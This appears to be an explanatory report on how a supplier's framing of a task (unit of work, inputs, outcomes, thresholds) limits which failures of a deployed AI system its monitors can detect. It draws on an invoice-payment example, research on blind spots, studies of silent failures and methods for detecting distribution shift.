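# How a Supplier's Description of a Task Determines Which AI Failures a Deployment Can Detect

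## What a task framing is and how it gets into an AI product

A task framing is the set of choices that turns a piece of work into something a system can do and somebody can score. Before a company can sell software for a loosely defined activity such as paying bills or reading scans, someone has to decide what counts as one case, which facts go in and what result counts as right. The organisation that builds or sells the system (the supplier) usually decides all this before the organisation that uses it (the deployer) has signed anything. The EU AI Act presupposes this arrangement. Its *Article 3* defines "instructions for use" as the information that the provider, the Act's term for the supplier, gives the deployer about a system's intended purpose and proper use. The provider also defines the intended purpose, which is the use it intends for the system, "including the specific context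 and conditions of use", according to the wording quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*.

The same choices usually shape the tests, the dashboard and the error reports. If the deployer's work differs from what the supplier had in mind, the system can fail in ways that none of these will detect.

### An invoice tool and seven choices

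Suppose a manufacturing firm buys a tool that pays its bills. The tool compares each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, which accountants call a three-way match. It pays the invoice if all three agree and otherwise holds it for a clerk. The supplier built the tool for customers whose warehouse staff mark goods as received only once the whole order has arrived, so "received" in their databases means "received in full".

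At this firm it doesn't, because staff make the entry when the first pallet arrives so that the sales team can start promising stock. If part of the order is missing, they write the shortfall on the paper delivery note and put the note in a folder. Clerks used to check the folder before paying. Nobody mentioned it when the firm bought the tool, because the clerks saw nothing notable about it and the supplier's staff had no reason to ask. The tool now pays in full for goods that never arrived, and every screen the finance manager can open shows a normal payment.

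This kind of difference between the process the supplier assumed and the one people actually carry out is a workflow misfit. It occurs within a framing that has seven parts.

| Framing choice | What the supplier settled on | Where the choice ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work: what one case is | One invoice, as opposed to one order or one delivery | Rows of the training data and test set; the count on the dashboard |
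| Recorded inputs: the facts the system has | Invoice, purchase order, received entry | Fields the model can use; fields an investigator can look up later |
| Outcome: what makes a case right or wrong | A payment is correct unless a clerk reverses it | Labels in the training data and test set |
| Eligible cases | Invoices with an order number and a received entry | The filter on the training data; the denominator of every percentage |
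| Timing | Payment on the due date; the case closes with the monthly accounts | Facts available at the decision; the cut-off for late corrections |
| Expected response of users | Clerks check held invoices and leave the rest alone | The alarm threshold; who has access to the error-report form |
| Measure of success | Share of eligible invoices paid on time and not reversed | The choice between candidate models; the headline figure |

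Each case has an outcome, and the measure of success adds up the outcomes of many cases. Here the outcome is a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in place of the result people care about. The firm wants to pay for what it received, and "no clerk reversed the payment" is a decent proxy for that only while clerks have some way of finding out about short deliveries.

### One assumption in six places

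The training data consists of past invoices from the supplier's earlier customers. For those customers, a "received" entry did mean complete, so the labels were mostly right. The trained model gives a low risk score to any invoice whose three documents agree. It does well on the test set, which comes from the same customers.

The supplier also sets the alarm threshold, the score above which the tool holds an invoice, so that clerks get a manageable number of holds. An invoice for a short delivery scores as low as one for a complete delivery because the documents are identical, so a lower threshold would hold more invoices without picking out the short deliveries. The figures on the dashboard improve after the switch, since clerks no longer delay payments while they look through the folder. The error-report form's categories are "wrong amount", "wrong payee", "duplicate" and "paid late", and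 only clerks have a login, so a warehouse worker who knows about the missing pallet can't use the form to report it.

The model and the checks on it therefore rely on the same interpretation of one field, so their agreement confirms very little. Passi and Barocas (2019) make the general point in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that if the training data and the test data contain the same labelling mistake, there is no way to know when the model is wrong. Their example is policing, where developers use arrests as a stand-in for crime and then test the model against more arrests.

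Some wrong assumptions don't spread this far. If the supplier had only assumed the wrong payment date, sellers would have complained about late money, clerks would have ticked "paid late", and the number would have changed. The supplier also had one chance to discover the folder. If it had tested the tool on the firm's own past invoices, it would have found some that clerks had refused to pay even though all three documents agreed. A curious engineer would have phoned to ask why, though one in a hurry would have dismissed the refusals as noisy data.

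### Four earlier versions of the idea

Data scientists call the supplier's part of this problem formulation, which means turning a loose goal into a prediction that available data can support. For a study by Passi and Barocas, one of the two researchers spent six months inside a corporate data science team and followed a project for a company that sells car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. The goal was better leads, which the business team took to mean people whom a given dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their approval decisions, so the team fell back on credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads and only as rough ranges, and finally on whether a score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies". Under the last version, a person below 500 might never reach a dealer, even one who had financed such people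 before. The models did little better than chance near that threshold and the company halted the project, so the case shows how a definition drifts towards the available data but provides no evidence about harm in use. The drift doesn't seem peculiar to one company. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who described building their target variables from whatever data existed and trading validity against simplicity, predictability, portability and cost.

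Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, gave the name "framing trap" to the mistake of modelling only part of the system over which a property, in their case fairness, has to hold. Suppose a supplier guarantees that a risk score for defendants awaiting trial will keep racial disparity below some limit, provided the court uses certain cut-offs. Judges follow such scores only some of the time. The guarantee weakens when they depart from the cut-offs, and it may give no assurance at all if they depart more readily for some kinds of defendant. The invoice tool's boundary includes three documents but leaves out the folder and the clerk who read it. They also describe a related "portability trap", in which a design made for one social setting misleads in another, and they blame a computing culture that prizes reusable code. Suppliers also have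 a commercial reason to reuse designs, since software that needs rebuilding for every customer is hard to sell as a product.

Safety researchers have described the same gap, starting from the work itself. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) distinguishes work-as-imagined, the assumptions people hold about how work should go, from work-as-done, what happens in a specific case or as a routine. People who plan their own day quickly notice the difference and adjust, but those who plan other people's work from another place and time get little feedback and rely on late or partly obsolete information. AI suppliers are among the most distant of these planners. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams present the distinction as a way to compare expected and actual work without insisting that either is correct. The paper folder is arguably a bad habit, and the best fix may be for the warehouse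 to type in quantities, but the tool will overpay until someone does.

The closest research is on packaged business software. Soh, Kien and Tay-Yap (2000), in *Enterprise Resource Planning*, studied public hospitals in Singapore that had bought the same package for finance, materials and patient management, drawing their examples from one hospital's documents and staff. The billing module handled complicated insurance claims but didn't properly provide for patients who paid at the counter or in instalments, because its designers had Western health systems in mind. The standard reports also lacked "bed class", the number of beds in a patient's room, which determines the government subsidy. The hospitals could hardly miss that gap because they needed the figure to get reimbursed. Missing validation checks, which the study calls control misfits, were less noticeable. They didn't affect day-to-day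 operation, so people can live with them for a long time. Few users understood the package, and few consultants knew how the hospitals worked. Jegorova and Grabis (2025), in *Resolving System-Organizational Misfits*, found that researchers still define "misfit" in different ways and rarely compare how well the remedies work.

In *Why AI Deployment Fails in Organisations*, Rieskamp, Budnik and Mirbabaie (2025) apply the argument to AI. They sorted the problems in 91 studies using a 1977 list of designers' bad habits, which includes unexamined assumptions about users and a narrow focus on efficiency and cost. Interestingly, the old list fits, but sorting problems this way can't establish how often these habits cause a failure.

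### Failing, and finding out

In this report, a failure is a case where the system's result, together with what people do with it, falls short of the deployer's purpose. The invoice tool therefore fails every time it pays for a missing pallet, even though it fully meets the supplier's specification.

*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this difference with 95 simulated software deliveries, which industry experts adapted from real projects. It scores AI agents on how much the delivered system improves the customer's own business metric. In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling company asks for a daily summary email and a chat box, and rules the system that codes drilling downtime out of scope. An engineer can deliver both items on time, pass every functional check and gain the company nothing. The company is losing money because an old script in the excluded system wrongly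 blames a contractor for some of the downtime. This leads to at least one disputed line a month, and the dispute suspends that month's credit.

The researchers also varied how much the agents knew at the start. On a scale where 0 is the unchanged system and 1 is an expert's solution, withholding the local rules and constraints lowered the three leading models' scores by 0.28 on average. Making the request vague, and then pointing it at the wrong problem, lowered them by only 0.04 more, although the uncertainty allows for a further loss of up to 0.14. For these models, small unstated facts like the one in the paper-folder example were a bigger obstacle than a badly defined problem, which Yang and colleagues had expected to be the main one. Part of the drop is a penalty for asking the customer's staff questions, and with rare exceptions the designers included a task only if doing literally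 what the sponsor asked scored 0.2 or less. The result therefore doesn't show how common such facts are in ordinary deliveries.

Many failures have nothing to do with framing. *OR-License* (2026), a test of AI agents on operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources), distinguishes solving a specified problem from formulating the right one, and notes that a working program can correctly implement the wrong formulation. Coding and delivery mistakes were the largest group of errors for only two of the eleven models. For one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol, they made up a third of errors.

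A failure can happen without anyone detecting it. Detection requires a person or a check to treat the failing case differently from a good one. Many deployments have monitors, which are automatic checks that run on the record and can raise an alarm. The record is everything the system stores about a case, including any outcome that someone enters later. A blind spot is a kind of failure that the checks in use cannot distinguish from normal operation. Whether a kind of failure is a blind spot therefore depends on those checks. Short deliveries, for example, were not a blind spot for the clerk with the folder.

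A deployer may not have a single, fixed purpose. At the car-loan company, staff disagreed about what made a lead good, and their idea of the goal changed with each new way of measuring it. A firm may want both early-payment discounts and exact payments, so one department will count some cases as failures that another counts as successes.

### Sensitivity, positive predictive value and AUROC

Suppliers tend to use a few standard measures to report how well a system sorts cases. Two of them are calculated from a four-cell table. In an invented example, a hospital screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease.

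| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the person | 40 true positives | 95 false positives |
| System does not flag the person | 10 false negatives (misses) | 855 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of real positive cases that the system flags: 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its counterpart for the other column, specificity, is the share of real negatives that the system leaves alone: 855 out of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are really positive: 40 out of 135, or about 30%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. With *p* for the share of people who have it,

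positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If the same system is moved to a hospital where 20% of those screened are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its positive predictive value rises to about 67% without any change to the software.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the scores behind a system's flags rank cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The ill patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a case, so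 a system with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases if its threshold is too high.

All these measures depend on knowing which column a case belongs in, and in practice that comes from the record. If another 50 people in the table had the disease but were never diagnosed, and the system flagged none of them, they would be counted among the 855 true negatives. The reported sensitivity would still be 80%, although the real figure would be 40%. The invoice tool's short deliveries are also counted as true negatives.

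### Every measurement leaves something out

An obvious objection is that every framing leaves something out, so an omission alone is no criticism of any particular framing. The writers above mostly concede this. Passi and Barocas hold that translations from goals to data problems are always imperfect and partial, and they don't fault the car-loan team for failing to find a perfect one. Selbst and colleagues call abstraction essential to computer science. Hollnagel doesn't expect imagined work to match actual work perfectly. A supplier that waited for a complete description of its customers' work would never ship anything, and a deployer that threw out the supplier's categories would have to invent its own, which would also have gaps.

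We can ask which failures a particular framing hides, and whether anything else would reveal them before they get expensive. A second source of information may help. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory quotes a review of ways to monitor hospital safety, which concluded that different methods "overlap very little" in the problems they detect. A new method will therefore probably find new problems, but also miss many that the old one caught.

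The invoice firm does have a second source, its annual stock count, which will come up short against the received entries. But the stock report's categories are "damaged", "stolen" and "miscounted", with none for a wrong received entry, so the warehouse manager may well investigate the shortfall as theft.

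## Why some failures leave no trace in the recorded data

The invoice tool pays for missing pallets because its database holds the same entries for a short delivery as for a complete one. More generally, let *W* be the true state of a case. For an invoice, *W* includes what was on the lorry, what the warehouse worker wrote on the delivery note and anything else that matters. The system stores a record *R* = *r*(*W*), where *r* is the process that turns real events into database entries, and acts only on *R*. If two different states produce the same record, the system has no basis for treating them differently.

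### Two months with the same records

Compare two months. Short deliveries are more common in the second, but every possible record turns up with the same probability in both. A monitor is then a function *m*(*r*), the probability that it raises an alarm on record *r*. This is always 0 or 1 for a fixed rule, and can lie in between for a rule with some randomness in it. The chance of an alarm on a randomly chosen case is

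P(alarm) = Σ P(*R* = *r*) × *m*(*r*), summed over all records *r*.

The true state affects this sum only through the probabilities of the records, and those are the same in both months. The monitor therefore raises alarms equally often in both.

Since this holds for every possible *m*, a more sophisticated monitor doesn't help, whether it is a neural network or a language model instructed to read each record and flag anything odd. Monitors for distribution shift (a change between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use) don't help either, because they compare records with other records. For a monitor that follows trends over a whole month, *R* can be the month's entire log, and the same argument works as long as the whole log has the same distribution in both months. A monitor that holds invoices equally often in both months can still catch some failures. For example, one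 that holds 2% of invoices at random will hold a few short deliveries by luck in both months.

Records rarely have exactly the same probabilities in both months, but the result weakens gradually as the difference grows. If the probability of every set of records differs by at most one percentage point between the two months, no monitor's alarm rate per case can change by more than one point. Small differences add up over thousands of cases, so a monitor on the whole log may detect a change that is practically impossible to detect in any single record.

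*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a person supervising a language model by reading its text. A model that knows the answer and a model that is making one up can both produce fluent, confident prose, and the paper concludes that the supervisor can't tell them apart from the text alone. This conclusion depends on the two kinds of text really being alike, which is a factual question about each model. It also doesn't cover a supervisor who looks the answer up elsewhere, because that adds information to *R*.

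### The fewest errors any rule can make

Given a record *r*, each possible action has some chance of being wrong. A rule that uses only *r* can do no better than choose the action with the smallest such chance, so the lowest error rate any rule can reach is

minimum error = Σ P(*r*) × (smallest chance of a wrong action given *r*), summed over all records *r*.

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any model can reach with the inputs it is given. Choosing at random between two actions can't beat it, because the average of two error rates is never lower than the smaller one. More training data may bring a model closer to this minimum but not below it.

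Suppose the manufacturing firm gets 5,000 invoices a month that look identical in the record, and 400 of them are for part-deliveries that it shouldn't pay in full. Paying all the invoices makes 400 errors, and holding them all makes 4,600. Holding a random half makes about 2,500, because about 200 invoices are wrongly paid and 2,300 wrongly held. The lowest achievable error rate is 8%, which the tool already reaches by paying everything. The supplier could truthfully claim that no competitor's model would make fewer errors on the same data.

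If part-deliveries rise to 1,000 a month and the record looks the same, the error rate goes from 8% to 20% without any monitor on the record detecting it. The best policy may also change. If a wrong payment costs the firm six times as much as a wrong hold, paying everything is cheaper than holding everything with 400 part-deliveries (2,400 against 4,600, counting a wrong hold as 1) but more expensive with 1,000 (6,000 against 4,000). The firm should then switch to holding everything, but it could not tell this from its database.

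### Adding a later outcome

All of this depends on the choice of *R*, which the firm can enlarge. Suppose the warehouse starts entering the counted quantity two weeks after each delivery. The two months now have different records, and a very simple monitor, the share of orders whose count falls short of the invoice, goes from 8% to 20%. Even if staff enter counts for only a random tenth of deliveries, the monitor will find about 40 shortfalls in one month and 100 in the other, a far larger difference than chance would explain.

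However, if payment is due before the count, the tool will still make the same wrong payments, because the lowest error it can achieve depends on what is in the record when it decides. The later count lets the firm notice the problem and ask for its money back.

The new entry must also depend on what actually arrived. The tool already stores one later outcome, whether a clerk reversed the payment, but that field adds no information now that clerks have stopped opening the folder.

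Delay matters too. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring running systems, illustrates this with toy machines. Each emits a normal signal as it runs and may at some point suffer an error that the observer can't see directly. If the normal signal continues after the error, no observer will ever know. If a different signal always follows sooner or later, the observer will find out, but there may be no limit on how long that takes. In another machine, the normal signal is missing at the moment of the error, so the observer can detect the error from the gap. The invoice database would contain gaps like this if warehouse staff left the "received" field blank for part-deliveries.

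### Clues in the fields the system does have

The main reply to the impossibility argument is that its premise is often false, because a missing fact may leave a statistical mark on the facts the system does store. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that relies on this assumption. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error with numerical rewards, often in a simulator. In the paper's motivating example, an agent learns to drive in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the agent's inputs don't distinguish an ambulance from an ordinary vehicle, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. Many real states map to one simulator state, just as many values of *W* can produce one *R*.

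They call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that correspond to it. This differs from the sense used so far because it covers any input on which the agent can go wrong, whether or not a check would catch the mistake.

The agent can't find these states by itself, even by looking for unusual inputs. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a longer version of the work, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) explain that outlier detection needs features that set the odd cases apart, which the agent lacks. The method instead uses a limited amount of feedback from an expert who knows the full real state and either corrects the agent as it acts or demonstrates the task.

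A single "unacceptable" verdict on the agent's action proves that a simulator state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" verdicts proves it safe, because the same simulator state may correspond to a different real state next time. The method estimates how noisy the expert's labels are and trains a classifier to predict which states the expert hasn't judged are likely blind spots. The agent asks for help in those states. The prediction assumes that blind spots correlate with features available to the agent, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

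The tests used two simple video games and a simulated expert. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It trained only with good fruit, but in the "real" version some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for standing directly under it. The agent's inputs don't include the type of fruit. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes and should stay low near copper ones, but its inputs don't include the pipes' material.

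The performance of the Catcher classifiers depended heavily on the source of their labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They tested the classifiers on states outside the feedback, using a lenient expert who objected only to the worst mistakes. Labels for randomly chosen states gave scores of 0.70 to 0.83, though the researchers concede that nobody gives feedback on random states in real life. Corrections gave 0.52, and demonstrations gave only 0.15 to 0.27. An expert player keeps well away from bad fruit, so the demonstrations contain few of the situations in which the agent would go wrong.

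The FlappyBird results show what the classifiers were worth in play, again with the lenient expert.

| When the agent asks for help | Reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |
| Classifier trained on corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations, every disagreement counted as a danger | −186 | 23% |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations, after the expert reviewed the disagreements | −373 | 5% |

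Corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking for help and always asking for it. The reviewed demonstrations did worse than no help. During the review, the expert accepted the agent's moves early in the flight, so the agent didn't ask for help there and flew high past the copper pipes.

The 2020 version also shows that a classifier's score can improve while the agent performs worse. Demonstrations from an expert who played acceptably but not perfectly were more varied, and the AUROC of the Catcher classifier rose from 0.6 to 0.96. But the agent's reward fell from about 45 to −10, because the method underestimated how common blind spots were and set its threshold for asking too high.

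The assumption holds by design in Catcher, because bad fruit falls only on the right and the agent has the fruit's position. Outside a game, it holds only if the chance of failure varies with something in the record, someone who knows the real state labels some cases, and the pattern continues beyond those cases.

Big orders are more likely to need a second lorry, so the invoice firm may well have a clue of this sort. Suppose the record now includes order size, and 1,000 of the 5,000 invoices are for large orders, which account for 300 of the 400 part-deliveries. A clerk who looks in the folder only for large orders will find 300 shortfalls in 1,000 look-ups, compared with about 80 in 1,000 random ones. Without the clerk, though, the minimum number of errors is still 400, because 700 of the 1,000 large orders are complete, so paying is still wrong less often than not paying. The clue is useful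 for deciding where to look, which is also how Ramakrishnan and colleagues use it.

Shortfalls among large orders could rise from 300 to 900 with no change in order sizes. The record would look the same, so the monitor would still miss the increase. If shortfalls depended only on something unrelated to every recorded field, such as who loaded the lorry, a clerk's labels would reveal only the overall shortfall rate.

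Two later studies from overlapping groups try to work out which input is missing. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) uses human demonstrations to identify features that people rely on and the agent lacks. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) separates mistakes caused by a missing input from ordinary slips. In one experiment, people cooked dishes from memory in a kitchen where the researchers had made salt and sugar indistinguishable. In another, a simulated agent couldn't tell red objects from green ones, and after 100 observations the method assigned a 70% probability to the correct diagnosis.

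The distinction is useful because training or reminders can address slips, whereas a missing input requires a new sensor or field. But the method requires an observer who already knows every relevant feature and the best action. It could confirm that the delivery note matters only if someone had already listed the note as a relevant feature.

### Checks nobody installed

Many failures go unnoticed even though the data would reveal them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines its title term as any situation where a system is failing, its measurements look normal and no other signal in use exposes the problem. The blindness is structural if no function of the available signals could distinguish the failing state from a healthy one, as in the proof above. It is incidental if a possible check would have caught the failure but nobody installed it, as when a chatbot leaks phone numbers without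 anyone noticing because nobody set up a pattern search on its output. Setting up the search would fix that blindness, while fixing structural blindness requires a new source of information.

It is hard to decide which signals count as available. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a library for training language models, where a wrong formula distorted the training while the usual curves looked healthy. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj's summary also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to catch the bug. The program needs those ratios to compute the wrong formula, so the blindness is arguably incidental by Bajaj's own definition.

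The invoice example has the same ambiguity. Short deliveries are a structural blind spot for the supplier, which has only the database, but an incidental one for the firm, which can check the folder down the corridor. A failure that the supplier's data can't reveal may therefore still be detectable from the buyer's other records.

Sometimes a failure goes unnoticed even though the system's own files record it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. In one of them, a program ran without its usual filter for five days because it looked for a file in three places, none of which was where the live system kept it. The tests passed because the test files reflected the same wrong assumption about location. The log contained a line about the problem, but nobody read it.

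Installing a check isn't always enough either. Wu found 67 checks that had done nothing for months because each was executing empty text. In an audit of 15 of the failures, the system's automatic governance checks had prevented none, though they could block 87% from recurring.

### Counting silent failures

Bajaj also tried to measure how common silent failures are. The dataset has 50 incidents, but 14 are composites Bajaj built from anonymised business cases. The other 36 come from public records such as court documents, regulators' filings, company post-mortems and press reports. Nineteen of those 36 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

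The share of silent failures among Bajaj's incidents can't be used to estimate how often AI failures are silent in general. Bajaj, an independent researcher working alone, picked the incidents by hand, and most had to be serious enough to interest a court, a regulator or a journalist. Crashes that an engineer fixes in ten minutes rarely attract that interest, and their absence raises the silent share. Failures that nobody has noticed are also missing, which lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Even a random sample of 36 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 68%.

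The labels also have problems. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation itself, a category that is silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) are silent. A second engineer sorted 20 incidents into Bajaj's failure categories and agreed on every one, but the check didn't cover whether an incident was silent. Bajaj describes the collection as failures of large language models, yet it includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which began operating in 1999.

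Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in the company's other cloud services. The researchers note that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from ones for other kinds of software. It was often users who reported that a model was giving bad answers. The AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and making the monitors more sensitive would have risked raising it further. These figures cover only one company, and the share of incidents reported by people may well have changed since early 2024, when the data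 ends.

A log like Microsoft's also includes only failures that somebody noticed. The same limit applies to Wu's finding that a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, because Wu's list included only failures with a completed post-mortem. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that runs language models for users, argues that issue trackers and reliability figures under-represent silent failures because most deployments have no way to notice them. The invoice firm's incident log would show no short deliveries, whether there were 400 or 1,000 that month.

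## What distribution-shift monitors catch and miss

The outcomes that would show whether a model is right often arrive late, and some are never recorded. A bank, for example, may not learn that a borrower has defaulted until months after the lending decision. Engineers therefore tend to monitor the model's inputs and investigate when recent ones look different from older ones. This can catch many failures, but it misses those that leave the recorded inputs unchanged.

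### Three kinds of shift

Let *X* be the inputs a model receives and *Y* the outcome it predicts. In a covariate shift, P(*X*) changes, so some inputs become more common, but P(*Y*|*X*), the chance of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. In a label shift, P(*Y*) changes, but P(*X*|*Y*), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. In a concept shift, P(*Y*|*X*) changes, so the same inputs now have different chances of each outcome.

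Suppose a clinic's software flags every patient with a fever as a flu case. The table shows four invented months with 1,000 patients each.

| Month | Patients with a fever | Flu among those with a fever | Flu among those without | Software's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 170 | 80 (47%) | 20 (2%) | 110 |
| Covariate shift | 310 | 146 (47%) | 17 (2%) | 181 |
| Label shift | 310 | 240 (77%) | 60 (9%) | 130 |
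| Concept shift | 170 | 30 (18%) | 70 (8%) | 210 |

In the covariate-shift month, a neighbouring clinic starts sending over its feverish patients. In the label-shift month, flu cases triple from 100 to 300. As before, 80% of patients with flu and 10% of everyone else have a fever. In the concept-shift month, a new strain of flu that rarely causes a fever arrives alongside another virus that often does.

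The categories overlap a little. A fever is stronger evidence of flu when flu is common, so P(*Y*|*X*) changes in the label-shift month too. Researchers still treat label shift separately because the link from outcome to inputs stays fixed, which lets them work out how much the outcome's frequency has changed.

### How a standard monitor works

An engineer first chooses a reference window, such as the 1,000 patients from a typical month, and a live window, such as the latest 1,000. A two-sample test then measures how much the two windows differ on an input such as body temperature. The widely used Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of patients at or below each temperature in each window, and takes the largest difference between the two shares. If both windows came from the same population, this difference would exceed about 0.06 only one time in twenty, so the engineer might set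 the threshold there. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and someone investigates.

In the covariate-shift and label-shift months, the share of patients without a fever drops from 83% to 69%. The difference is at least 0.14, so the monitor raises an alarm. In the concept-shift month, temperatures can have the same distribution as usual, in which case the monitor raises no alarm even though that month has the most errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) calls this kind of change an "irreducible blind spot" for any monitor that works without labels (the correct outcomes).

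The monitor can also raise alarms about shifts that have little effect on the model's accuracy. The threshold shrinks as the windows grow, and is about 0.006 when each window has 100,000 patients. A rise in the share of feverish patients from 17% to 18% would then set off an alarm, although under a covariate shift it would add only about five errors per 1,000 patients. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, also notes that the shifts found by comparing distributions may not affect a model's overall performance.

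Testing more inputs makes false alarms more likely. With 22 unrelated inputs, each tested at the one-in-twenty level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 68% every time the monitor runs. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation with 22 inputs and a different measure of distance, in which alerts appeared before any real drift and didn't become more common as the drift grew.

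Even a large, real shift may be harmless. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet et al., 2024) describes a web shop's model for predicting which customers will leave. If the shop runs a marketing campaign aimed at young people, the mix of customer ages changes but the model still works. If a competitor runs one, the shop's young customers visit fewer pages and start to leave for reasons not reflected in the model's training data. Both campaigns change the inputs, and a monitor without labels can't show which one has made the model wrong.

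Labels help a lot when they are available. Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, tested detectors on artificial data streams, each with 90,000 cases and five real changes. OCDD, which uses only the inputs, raised between 67 and 190 false alarms per stream. DDM, which tracks the model's mistakes, never raised more than four. DDM was slower to react, but a detector that raises alarms almost constantly will appear fast even if its alarms are unrelated to the changes. DDM's advantage depends on getting the labels promptly. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a detector based on outcomes reacted soon after the model got worse if labels were instant, but with the delays of months or years that are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never reacted before the simulation ended.

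### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

The clinic can't tell from this kind of alarm how many mistakes its software is making. Estimating the error rate directly from the new patients' unlabelled data would be more useful.

The covariate-shift and label-shift months show why this is difficult. In both, the clinic's unlabelled data consists of 310 patients with a fever and 690 without. If the clinic knows that the shift is a covariate shift, it can apply the usual flu rates to each group and get 181 errors, or 18%. If it knows that the shift is a label shift, it can solve for *p*, the share of patients with flu:

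0.8 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.31, so *p* = 0.3,

which gives 130 errors, or 13%. If the clinic knows neither, any error rate is possible. Perhaps all 310 feverish patients have flu and nobody else does, which would make the software perfect, or perhaps it is the other way round and the software is always wrong.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled data from the old conditions and unlabelled data from the new ones are not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy. That also requires assumptions that determine P(*Y*|*X*) in the new conditions. Every estimation method therefore depends on an assumption about the shift and may fail if a different kind of shift occurs.

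Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, assumes that a model's confidence remains a good guide to its correctness. If the model was 89% accurate on the old data, the method finds the confidence level that 89% of the old cases exceed. Its estimate of the new accuracy is the share of new cases above that level. In their experiments, mostly on images, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But in the clinic's concept-shift month, the temperatures are the same as usual, so the software's confidence is too. The method would still estimate 89% accuracy, although the true figure is 79%.

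Estimation can still be useful despite this result, but someone has to justify the assumption using evidence other than the unlabelled data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) say in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that it is difficult or impossible to determine how badly real data violates such assumptions.

A wrong assumption about what has changed can produce a worse performance estimate than assuming that nothing has. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones, which is right for a covariate shift. When they simulated users becoming less active, its estimates were off by 0.01 on average, compared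 with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then simulated a database fault that set half the users' recorded activity to zero, although the users' behaviour had not changed. Importance weighting was now off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. A method that assumes only the recording has changed was off by 0.05 for the database fault and 0.41 for the real change in behaviour.

### Disagreement between plausible models

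A monitor that only has to detect when a model gets worse may not need an accurate estimate of the model's performance. One approach relies on the fact that many models can fit the same training data about equally well. Suppose one flu model uses temperature and another uses coughing. They agree as long as patients tend to have both symptoms or neither. If the clinic begins to see feverish patients who don't cough, the models will disagree about those patients, and at least one must be wrong.

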